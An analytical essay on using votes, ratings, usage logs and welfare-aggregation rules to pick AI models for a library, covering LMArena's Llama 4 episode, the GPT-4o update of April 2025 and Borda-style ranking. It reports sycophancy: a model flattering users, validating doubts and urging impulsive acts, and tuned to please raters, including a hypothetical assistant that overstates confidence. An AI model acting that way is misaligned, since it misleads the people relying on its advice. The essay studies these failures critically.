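In the spring of 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the publicly released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version that had won the votes. Meta had labelled that version experimental, but many people assumed it was the same as the public model. The leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A library that chose Llama 4 because of its rank would have installed a different assistant from the one people had voted for.

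*The Leaderboard Illusion* analysed data on about 2 million contests. Many of its researchers were at Cohere, a rival model company. The paper reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Companies could see how each version scored and publish only the best.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the scores' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But such noise still raises a company's published score if the company publishes only its highest one.

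Estimates differ on how much a developer gains by testing several versions of a model and releasing the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes its simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replies that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, which is more than half the gap between first and fifteenth place on the November list. If the winner had 1,000 votes and then received another 2,000 after release, its combined score would still be about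 7 points too high. Counting only the votes cast after release would remove this error.

Collecting new votes doesn't remove the effect of choosing between versions that really differ. Suppose a company tests one version that corrects users bluntly and another that praises them first. If voters prefer the praise, the second version will keep its lead however many votes it receives. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. This argument holds if voters reliably favour the assistants that serve people best. If voters also reward flattery, private testing helps companies find the most flattering version and release it to everybody.

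Votes can also shape a model through training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment in which increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70% raised its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how much the training would have raised the model's score with human voters. That objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on the kinds of request found on one site without improving much elsewhere.

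Several rules have changed since. In September 2025, the site began marking a model's score as preliminary if the company had tested the model anonymously before release. The mark stays until enough new votes come in. The site also began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises a public list of retired models. Companies can still test several private versions, see the results and withdraw versions before release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended publishing every score, with no option to withdraw.

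Very few votes can decide a close race for first place. Researchers at MIT and IBM changed the leader in an older set of Arena data by removing 2 of 57,477 votes, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. They searched for the two most influential votes, so a random mistake would rarely have the same effect. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, so a library that picked the wrong one would probably have lost little, but those two votes would matter to a company that wants to advertise first place.

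### A protocol for the library

The library should test the assistants that its visitors will get. It can buy access through an ordinary account, without telling the companies, so that they can't supply a special version. It should fix the list of candidates and their settings before the trial and publish every result, including the poor ones.

Each visitor brings a task she needs to do and works on it with all three assistants, for at least five turns each. She starts a new conversation with each one, because earlier replies can influence later votes. When Arena turned ordinary chats into contests partway through, models had an advantage if the earlier replies came from a model made by the same company. Voters in those contests also favoured the reply on the left, while participants in PRISM-X slightly favoured the model on the far right. The librarians should therefore shuffle the assistants'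 positions for each visitor, and they should also hide the assistants' names.

At the end, each visitor ranks the assistants and then rates each one from 0 to 100. The librarians decide in advance which measure will settle the choice. Many visitors will give ratings that contradict their rankings, but this matters little if the same assistant wins overall on both measures. If different assistants win, the library should report that the result is too close to call from preferences alone. Asking about prices would add little unless visitors had to spend real money.

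The library also needs to measure how much the ratings vary by chance. For a quarter of the visitors, it could add a fourth "assistant" that is secretly a second copy of one of the three. If the copies' average ratings differ by 3 points, a 2-point lead between two different assistants could easily be due to chance. The library should also invite some visitors back a week later with a new task, and shuffle the names and positions again. A visitor whose favourite changes may have had no strong preference, or may need different assistants for different tasks. Her ratings from both days will help the librarians tell which.

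The librarians should publish each assistant's average reply length beside its ratings, with results before and after adjusting for length. If the adjustment changes the winner, they can instruct the wordier assistant to be brief and have visitors compare its short and long replies to the same request. They should analyze screen-reader users' answers separately, because people who listen to entire replies may want much shorter ones.

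## Reading what people choose and keep using

Suppose the library leaves all three assistants on its computers for two months after the trial and logs which one each visitor opens. The log has an advantage over ratings and votes because visitors are doing tasks they need to do and must live with the results. Someone who has used an assistant for four benefit claims also knows more about it than someone who has read one reply.

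When Ruth, one of the visitors, opens assistant A although B is a click away, an economist infers that she prefers A. To infer that A also serves her better, the economist has to assume that Ruth knows what the assistants do and how good their answers turn out to be. The economist also has to assume that switching is easy, because otherwise Ruth may be staying with A only to avoid the trouble. Her aims must be stable enough that she will later be glad of today's choice, and she needs the self-control to act on them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) points out that failing to reach a goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail. A man who means to practise his written English but always lets the assistant write his emails may still want to learn.

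### Do users know the options?

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults in June 2026 who had used an assistant in the past month. Zou, who works at the company Profound, recruited the participants through Prolific and weighted their answers to match the ages and education of Americans who use AI.

| Assistant | Have heard of it | Used it in the past month | Use it as their main assistant |
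|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99% | 86% | 58% |
| Gemini | 96% | 77% | 25% |
| Claude | 79% | 34% | 7% |
| Copilot | 79% | 35% | 4% |
| DeepSeek | 45% | 10% | 1% |

More than half of these users had never heard of DeepSeek, so its 1% share is weak evidence of how well it would suit them. Even people who have heard of an assistant may misjudge it. Among those who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. Using Claude may lead people to trust it, or people who already trust it may be more likely to try it. As Zou acknowledges, a single survey can't separate these explanations. If experience explains even part of the gap, some people who avoid Claude would trust it if they tried it.

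People also lack information about the assistants they use every day. More than 80% of the participants were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% didn't know whether their own assistant's maker trained models on those conversations. In a hypothetical choice between subscription plans, they valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month and keeping the conversations out of training at $2.97. Someone who doesn't know her assistant's policy can't act on her preference about it, so her choice of assistant doesn't reveal that preference.

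Visitors soon find out whether some answers are right, like the one about the bus to the hospital. But people have almost no way to check an answer about how two medicines interact, according to *The Battle for AI Isn't About Models. It's About Habits*, a commentary by the trade publication PYMNTS. Visitors may therefore keep returning to an assistant whose advice on medicines is wrong.

### Habits and defaults

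Researchers disagree about how hard it is to switch assistants. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through online technology communities. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82% used at least two, and the researchers concluded that switching costs are negligible. In Zou's broader sample, about four in five people had tried a second assistant, but only 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. Opening a second account is easy, but moving to it means leaving behind saved preferences, files and past conversations, and learning how to get good answers from a new assistant.

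Habit also affects which chatbot people use. People who mainly use Claude gave habit a lower score as a reason for their choice than any other group did, but still rated it 3.3 out of 5. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. The researchers attributed this to habit and to ChatGPT having come first, but part of the gap may exist because people who started elsewhere had different needs from the beginning.

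Businesses stick with models too. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined purchases through OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to many companies' models. Customers adopted improved models within weeks, yet demand for individual models was more persistent than the apparent ease of switching would suggest. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that most firms concentrate their use on one model, although more of them now try several. A firm may stay with a model because it works well or because testing another would take staff time, and researchers can't tell which from its bills.

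Sometimes the user hasn't made the choice. Zou found that only 28% of people with a paid Copilot plan paid for it themselves. An employer or school supplied the rest of the plans, so those subscriptions reflect what purchasing departments wanted. Google has built Gemini into its search engine and email, and *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a study of app-store data, describes broad distribution as part of the company's strategy. That may help explain why 77% of Zou's participants had used Gemini in the past month but only 25% made it their main assistant.

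The library can measure the effect of its defaults. Suppose it randomly chooses each week whether A's or B's icon comes first. If visitors open A 70% of the time when its icon comes first and 46% when B's does, position shifts their choices by 24 percentage points. Averaged over both orders, A gets 58%. A library that always put A first would overestimate A's popularity by 12 points and couldn't detect the error.

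Self-control is harder to test. The bookkeeping student who wanted to attempt each problem herself still opened the assistant with worked answers when the library was about to close. The librarians could let her choose each Monday which assistant her account will open on Thursday evening. If she picks the demanding one but overrides that choice every Thursday, her preferences conflict, and the usage log records only Thursday's choice. Her Monday choice isn't necessarily wiser, since she may have forgotten how tired she gets.

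### Putting a money value on access

Economists often use people's choices to estimate a product's value in money. *Consumer surplus* is the value a person gets from a product beyond what she pays for it. Suppose Ruth, Samir and Joan use the library's assistants for free and would have to be paid at least $2, $10 and $90 respectively to go without them for a month. Their total surplus is $102, an average of $34, although the median is $10. If the library charged $5 a month, Ruth would stop using them, and the other two would have surpluses of $5 and $85, or $90 in total.

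Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated these values for Americans who use AI. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a single amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each amount traces a demand curve, and the area under the curve gives the average value.

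| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a month's access | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American adults using AI | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total value over a year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Half the users in 2026 would have given up every assistant for a month for less than $12. The average is ten times higher because some people value access very highly. About 12% refused even $500, and counting each of them at that amount adds $60 to the average. The researchers capped everyone's value at $500, so the true total could be higher. But the offers were hypothetical, and the researchers left out harms such as addiction and loss of expertise.

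The library can't use this total to choose which assistant to install, because the question was about losing all AI tools together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no significant difference between the valuations of people who used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Samir might need $10 to give up every assistant but only 50 cents to give up A while keeping B. The library needs the second figure, which is harder to measure.

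Dollar valuations also depend on what people can afford, so adding them up could give a rich visitor's holiday plans more weight than a poor visitor's benefit claim. Income was only weakly related to valuation in this survey, so the problem may be small for AI tools in general, but a library with many poor visitors should check.

People may put a high value on a product even if it doesn't improve their lives, as an experiment on Facebook shows. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked American users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The typical answer was around $100. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group to do it before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left reported slightly higher well-being (about 0.09 standard deviations) than those who stayed. Afterwards, the people who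 had left used Facebook less and put a lower value on it.

The users may have overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, or habit may have kept them there. But leaving also made them less informed about the news, and a person can reasonably care about being informed even if it doesn't make her happier. If we judge welfare by how people feel, $100 a month greatly overstated Facebook's value to them. We can't assume the same of assistants, which people often use to get work done, but the survey of AI users used almost the same question, so its answers could be wrong in the same way.

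### Estimating surplus from Arena votes

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, tried to find out how much more users gained from assistants as the models improved. The paper, a preliminary draft dated December 2025, draws on 241,768 Arena contests from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025, about half of them in English. Caoui assumed that voters compare replies roughly like this:

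value of a reply = taste for its style + taste for the model's abilities + the model's unexplained appeal + chance

Style includes length, tables, reading level and tone, while abilities include scores on standard tests. Tastes can vary with the person and the request, so someone may want a table when comparing phones but not when writing a poem. A voter picks the more valuable reply, or "both are bad" if neither reaches a minimum value.

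Caoui used the votes to estimate how much people value each feature. He then applied those values to the models on the market in July 2024 and July 2025, using a mix of requests like the one OpenAI had reported for ChatGPT. He estimates that users' surplus rose by 38% over the year if they pick the best model for every request, and by 54% if each user sticks with one company. He attributes 61% of the average user's gain to the models' greater ability, and 71% of the gain in coding. Tone, readability and formatting account for nearly half of the gain in practical advice.

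Arena voters pay nothing, so their votes can give a percentage gain but not a dollar amount. To estimate the gain in dollars, Caoui applied his percentages to an earlier survey estimate that access was worth $98 a month in 2024. The result was a gain of $37 to $53 per user per month. That implies access was worth $135 to $151 a month by July 2025, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average for that month at $98. The two methods may be measuring different things, or one of the estimates may be wrong. The dollar figures deserve much less confidence than the finding that voters preferred the newer models.

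The votes that Caoui calls revealed preferences are a weak kind of revealed choice, because a voter gives nothing up and doesn't have to use the assistant she votes for. She may be testing the models with a riddle whose answer she already knows. Caoui notes that Arena attracts technically minded people, who may react more strongly than others to differences between replies, so he treats his estimates of the gains from better models as upper limits. The contests also leave out prices, switching costs and connections to other products.

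But Arena hides the assistants' names, so brand loyalty and defaults don't distort its votes as they do usage logs. Votes and logs have partly different weaknesses, and an assistant that does well in both is a safer choice than one that does well in only one. Both can still be wrong in the same way. Voters in Caoui's data strongly disliked tentative replies, so his method counts a more confident tone as a gain to the user. If a visitor asks whether she can appeal a benefit decision and the honest answer is "possibly", an assistant that tells her "yes" could increase her measured surplus and cause her to lose the appeal.

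### Time spent and the inversion problem

Usage logs also record how long people spend with each assistant. Product teams often want that time to increase, but the library has less reason to. Time spent is as ambiguous a sign as the amount people wrote to each model in PRISM-X. A visitor may spend forty minutes with A because it is taking her carefully through a difficult form or because it keeps misunderstanding her. A lonely visitor may stay because A is pleasant to talk to.

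Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that programs that learn from people's behaviour should infer the state of mind behind it instead of only predicting the behaviour. Designers of recommendation systems hope to identify what people prefer, but the systems predict clicks, and people can click mindlessly. The paper gives the example of a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks itself. If she eats crisps absent-mindedly while cooking, a pantry that predicts her behaviour perfectly will always have crisps, and she will keep eating them. The accurate predictions would then look like proof that she wanted the crisps.

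Inferring someone's state of mind means working backwards from an effect to its possible causes. Suppose the librarians believe that A confuses 30% of visitors, and that 60% of confused visitors have long sessions, compared with 30% of the others. Out of every 100 visitors, 18 would be confused and have a long session, and 21 would have a long session without being confused. A long session therefore raises the chance that a visitor is confused from 30% to 46%, which is too uncertain to act on. Suppose the log also records whether visitors rephrase the same question three times. Among those with long sessions, half of the confused visitors do this, compared with a tenth of the others. A visitor who has a long session and rephrases a question three times then has about an 81% chance of being confused.

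The answer depends on the librarians' assumptions about how confused people behave, so they would need to check those assumptions by watching or interviewing some visitors. More log data of the same kind may not help. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) built a model that infers people's preferences together with their false beliefs and biases, and found that a few observed actions often fit several explanations. The research on Occam's razor shows that different combinations of aims and mistakes can lead to the same behaviour, and that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough to identify the right one. If the man who wanted to practise his English lets the assistant write all his emails, the librarians can learn why more easily by asking him than by collecting another year of emails.

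### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI has unusually good information about what its users like, and it explains in the same document how that information contributed to the mistake.

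Training scores a model's replies with a set of *reward signals* and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a small change can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs ratings give them 5 and 9. If thumbs ratings make up 30% of the total score, the candid reply wins by 7.1 to 6.9. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

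Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, which generally looked good. It also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users get the new version while others keep the old one. In these tests, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it had both stated preferences and revealed choices. The results suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test designed to measure sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

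OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions in response to what it had seen, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

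User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem after release. A thumbs-up rates only one reply, and praise for one business plan may seem deserved. Someone who sees the model praise every plan, including a friend's terrible one, can recognise the pattern. People may therefore judge an assistant better after seeing many of its replies, including replies to others. The library could show visitors how an assistant responded to ten people's work, good and bad, before asking whether they want it to judge theirs.

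OpenAI's account shows that ratings, comparisons and usage can all favour a version of an assistant that its maker then judges unfit to keep. It doesn't show whether the update left users worse off, because the company published no measurements of how they fared. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but an assistant that gradually teaches people to expect praise could score well on that measure too. Trials in which people choose between sycophantic and other assistants can test the effect of flattery more directly.

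### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 later in 2025, users protested, and the company brought the older model back. Caoui attributes the reversal to users' lasting preference for GPT-4o's style, despite GPT-5's greater ability. Users protested again when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2026. OpenAI had already undone the April 2025 update, so these users were defending a version that the company had considered acceptable.

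The protests may reflect a real loss. People who had worked with GPT-4o for a year had learned how to phrase requests and when to distrust its answers, and had to learn this again with another model. A replacement can do better on mathematics tests and still be worse at helping somebody write to an estranged brother. For some people, the conversations themselves may have been the benefit. In Zou's survey, between 28% and 38% of users in each age group used AI for companionship. Under a desire theory of welfare, losing a companion one wants counts as a loss, whatever an outsider thinks of the companion.

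But protests are poor evidence that GPT-4o had been good for the people who complained. Someone who saw less of her friends because she depended on it would also be upset to lose it, perhaps more than someone who used it for cooking. Facebook users, too, asked for substantial sums to leave the site and then felt slightly better without it. And because only some users choose to protest, even thousands of angry messages don't show how most users fared, or how many stopped using the model without regret.

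Both accounts can be true of different people, or even of the same person. To learn which losses matter most, an evaluator would need to know how people were doing before the withdrawal and follow them afterwards. Asking whether they still miss the model wouldn't be enough, because people also adjust to real losses. If the library had to withdraw assistant A, it could ask regular users in advance what they rely on it for, offer B alongside it for a month, and check on the same tasks three months later. A visitor who has stopped applying for jobs because B's drafts confuse her has lost more, even if she never complained, than one who enjoyed A and still misses it but writes her letters as well as before.

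## Combining individual judgments into one ranking

When a library changes its assistant, some visitors lose more than others gain, so the librarians need a way to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Suppose a branch has 100 regular visitors, and the librarians know how well each of three assistants would serve each visitor. Eighty visitors read replies on a screen, and twenty listen to them through a screen reader. Assistant A writes dense replies full of tables, which are quick to scan but unpleasant to listen to. B writes plain paragraphs, and C writes short replies meant for listening. We score welfare from 0 to 100 and assume for now that a point means the same for everyone.

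| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 readers | 62 | 60 | 50 |
| 20 listeners | 20 | 45 | 55 |
| Average | 53.6 | **57.0** | 51.0 |
| Score of the worse-off group | 20 | 45 | **50** |

If everyone votes for the assistant that serves them better, A beats each of the others by 80 votes to 20. B has the highest average. A librarian who looks only at whichever group fares worse would choose C. More data couldn't settle this disagreement, because the librarians already know everything about how the visitors would fare.

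### Four rules for choosing

The simplest rule is to add up everyone's welfare and choose the assistant with the highest total, which is also the highest average when the number of people is fixed. Under this rule, the library would install B. Replacing A with B takes 2 points from each of the 80 readers, or 160 in all, and gives 25 points to each of the 20 listeners, or 500. The rule requires comparing welfare between people, as Harsanyi (2008) does in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* when he wonders which of his friends would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. Harsanyi also argued for the rule from impartiality. Somebody who had an equal chance of being any of the 100 visitors, and wanted the best prospects for herself, would pick the assistant with the highest average.

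The main objection to using a sum is that it doesn't depend on who gets the points. Suppose a fourth assistant, D, gave the readers 70 and the listeners 10. Its average would be 58, so it would beat B, even though each listener would get 35 fewer points than with B and each reader only 10 more.

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, discusses a relevant case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the other would from the city. Nagel thinks it is still more urgent to help the child who is worse off, though other considerations might outweigh this. Parfit calls the general idea the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more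 the worse off these people are."

One way to apply the Priority View is to add up the square roots of people's scores instead of the scores themselves. A rise from 10 to 20 then adds 1.3 to the total, while a rise from 60 to 70 adds 0.6. The square roots average 7.54 for B and 7.33 for D, so the library would keep B.

Giving priority to the worse off is different from valuing equality. An assistant that gave all 100 visitors a score of 20 would treat them equally. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would have to find something good in that result, but someone who holds the Priority View would not have to. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

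Parfit admits that his view doesn't determine how much priority the worse off should get, which is its main weakness as a rule for evaluators. Moving from B to C takes 10 points from each of 80 readers and gives 10 to each of 20 listeners. This is justified only if a point gained between 45 and 55 counts, on average, more than four times as much as a point lost between 60 and 50. Few people would give the worse off that much priority, but an evaluator could, and she should publish her weights so that others can see how much they affected the result.

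She must also decide what "worse off" means. Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off in their lives as a whole from those who are worse off at the time. A retired judge who uses a screen reader may have a much better life than a reader facing eviction, even though A serves the judge worse. The scores in the table cover only the part of welfare that depends on the assistant, so a library that wanted to prioritize people with hard lives would need to know more about its visitors.

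*Maximin* chooses the option under which the worst-off group does best. It favours C, whose lowest group score is 50. The political philosopher John Rawls defended a principle of this kind for the basic institutions of society. He argued that people who didn't know what position they would occupy, and couldn't estimate their chances, would want to make the worst position as good as possible rather than gamble on getting a better one.

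But maximin depends only on the lowest score. Choosing C over B raises that score by 5 points and lowers every reader's score by 10. Maximin would still favour C if there were 80,000 readers and 20 listeners. Small groups are also more likely to produce extreme scores by chance, so one unlucky sample could decide the choice for the whole town.

Majority rule favours A. Its defenders can point out that everyone has an equal say and that anyone can check the count. Votes are also harder to exaggerate than ratings. If the library averaged ratings, B would win, with a total 340 points higher than A's. A reader who gave A 100 and B 0, instead of an honest 62 and 60, would shift the difference by 98 points in A's favour, so four such readers could put A ahead. In a vote between two assistants, a reader who slightly prefers A can only vote for A.

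The main objection to majority rule is that it ignores the size of gains and losses, so a reader's 2-point gain cancels a listener's 25-point loss. If the library made every decision this way, the listeners could lose every time. A minority has less reason to complain if it wins some of the votes.

I think B is the right choice, since two of the four rules support it and the readers would barely notice the difference from A. That judgment depends on the numbers in the table, which are valid only if the librarians can compare a reader's points with a listener's.

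### Comparing one person's points with another's

Many economists have denied that anyone can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Harsanyi names Lionel Robbins, writing in 1932, as an especially influential opponent of such comparisons. We observe only our own feelings directly, so a user who rates an assistant 60 may be more satisfied with it than one who rates it 80.

Harsanyi points out that to add up welfare, we have to compare *differences*, such as whether a listener's gain from switching is larger than a reader's loss. Maximin requires us to compare *levels*, such as whether a listener with B is worse off than a reader with C. Suppose the listeners are harsh markers who give every assistant 30 points less than a reader would for an equally good experience. Adding 30 points back makes their scores 50, 75 and 85. B still has the highest total, because all three totals rise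 by 600 points. But maximin now selects B instead of C, because the lowest score is 60 with B and 50 with either of the others.

The sum can be wrong for a different reason. If the listeners spread their marks more widely than the readers do, their 25-point gap between A and B may equal fewer than 25 of the readers' points. If it equals fewer than 8, the readers' total loss from B would outweigh the listeners' gain, and A would be the best choice.

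An analyst may try to avoid the problem by rescaling everyone's ratings so that each person's favourite gets 100 and their least favourite gets 0. The listeners' ratings then become 0 for A, 71 for B and 100 for C.

| After rescaling | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 readers | 100 | 83.3 | 0 |
| 20 listeners | 0 | 71.4 | 100 |
| Average | 80.0 | 81.0 | 20.0 |

After rescaling, the readers' 12-point range counts as much as the listeners' 35-point range, as if both groups had the same amount at stake, and B's lead shrinks from 3.4 points to 1. B still wins only because C, the assistant with the lowest average, is on the list. If the library dropped C, each reader's rescaled ratings would be 100 for A and 0 for B, and each listener's would be the reverse. A would then win by 80 to 20, because rescaled ratings of two candidates are equivalent to votes.

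For an individual listener, the 71 means that she would be equally happy to have B for certain or to take a gamble with a 71% chance of C and a 29% chance of A. Harsanyi, following the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, used choices between gambles to measure how strong each of a person's preferences is compared with her others. Critics such as Rawls replied that such choices only show how people feel about gambling. Even if the method works for one person, it doesn't show whether the difference between a listener's worst and best assistants matters more than the difference between a reader's.

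Harsanyi replies to the sceptics that comparisons of different people's welfare can be mistaken and still be meaningful. He thinks the same psychological laws apply to everyone, and that differences in upbringing, experience and genes explain why people enjoy different things. We know those laws poorly, so we should expect errors, particularly about people whose backgrounds are very unlike ours. He allows that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much pleasure admirers get from esoteric abstract art, but he thinks few public decisions depend on them.

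In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng also defends such comparisons. He uses the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea that the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice could serve as a common unit. One difficulty is that someone who notices finer differences would then count for more.

A library may find it easier to compare what happens to people than how they feel. Rawls defined the worst off as those with the fewest "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than those with the lowest welfare. If A's tables cause a listener to miss the deadline for a benefit claim, while B's paragraphs take a reader ten seconds longer, the librarians can tell which loss is greater without measuring either person's happiness. Comparisons between two people who merely find different replies pleasant are much less certain.

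### Borda scores

Leaderboards combine votes on many assistants. One way is to give each assistant a *Borda score*, the share of its contests it would win if it met every rival equally often. If the library's 100 visitors always vote for the assistant that serves them better, A scores 80%, B 50% and C 20%. Jean-Charles de Borda was one of the eighteenth-century founders of the study of voting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

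*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) draws on earlier work showing that a single Bradley–Terry model, fitted to votes from people with different tastes, ranks the options in the same order as their Borda scores. A leaderboard such as Arena's therefore ranks assistants roughly as a Borda count would.

Borda scores can depend on which other assistants are on the list. Suppose 55 visitors to another branch rank the assistants A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 55 to 45, but B ranks first with a Borda score of 72.5% to A's 55%, because everybody prefers B to C. If C's maker withdraws it, A moves into first place. A ranking of models can change in the same way when a company adds or retires a weak one, even if nobody changes their mind about the rest.

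Every voting rule has some defect of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that a third option shouldn't change the order of the other two. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising solution is to use more information than rankings contain, including comparisons of welfare between people. The library would then again face the difficulties that Robbins raised, but it could consider how much the listeners stand to lose.

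The ranking also depends on how often each pair of assistants is compared. Gölz and colleagues note that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and that with some ways of choosing pairs, the top-ranked assistant could be worse than another by an arbitrarily large factor.

### How votes lose strength of feeling

So far, the visitors have always voted for the assistant that serves them better, even if the difference is tiny. In practice, people waver when two assistants are nearly as good. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with her own welfare in place of a score that everyone shares:

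P(she votes for A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (her welfare with A − her welfare with B)))

Here welfare runs from 0 to 1, so a reader's 62 becomes 0.62. The number β (beta) represents how decisively people vote. If a visitor would be 0.1 better off with one assistant than with the other, she votes for it 73% of the time at β = 10 and 99% at β = 50.

| Chance of a vote for A over B | β = 10 | β = 50 | Perfectly decisive |
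|---|---|---|---|
| A reader | 55.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| A listener | 7.6% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| All 100 visitors | 45.5% | 58.5% | 80% |

At β = 10, B wins, which is the right choice by the sum. The readers hardly care which they get, so their votes split almost evenly and the listeners decide the result. At β = 50, the readers reliably vote for A, which is slightly better for them, and A wins. The winner changes at about β = 25. So a population that votes more consistently can make a worse choice, because its votes show less about how much people care.

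Wavering preserves only some of the information about strength of feeling. At β = 10, a visitor who would be 0.25 better off with an assistant votes for it 92% of the time, and one who would be 0.5 better off does so 99% of the time. The second visitor has twice as much at stake but is only slightly more likely to vote for it. If the chance of a vote rose linearly with the welfare at stake, vote shares would always favour the assistant with the higher average welfare.

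The formula also assumes the same β for everyone. Suppose the listeners find it hard to compare two long spoken replies and vote at β = 2, while the readers vote at β = 10. A then wins with 51.5%, though nobody's welfare has changed. An evaluator can reduce this problem by giving listeners more time and more chances to compare.

### How much welfare a vote can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by *distortion*, the best possible average welfare divided by the average welfare under a voting rule. If A wins the vote in the library's case, the distortion is 57 / 53.6, or about 1.06. Regret, the difference between the two averages, is 3.4 points per person.

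They proved that the distortion can be much larger. When there are many options and each person casts one vote, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below:

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is 1.08 when β is 1 and very close to β / 2 once β is above about 5. At β = 10, the best assistant could therefore give people five times as much welfare on average as the one they get, and collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't narrow that gap.

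For example, in a group of 21 people, one person gets 100 points from a specialist assistant and nothing from any of the others. The other twenty each get 1 point from every ordinary assistant and nothing from the specialist one. At β = 10, the first person votes for the specialist assistant almost every time, and each of the other twenty votes for it 47.5% of the time, so it wins half its votes overall. The ordinary assistants also split their votes evenly with each other, so an analyst can't tell from the votes which assistant is the specialist. Yet the specialist assistant gives an average of 4.8 points per person, while each of the others gives 0.95.

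Collecting several votes from each person might help an analyst who records who cast them, because she could see that the same few people always choose the same assistant. Most familiar voting rules don't use this information. Gölz and colleagues show that, however many votes each person casts, the same limit applies to any rule that doesn't favour an option that loses all its contests. The library can do better by recording each visitor's full set of judgments and asking the most consistent visitors what they need.

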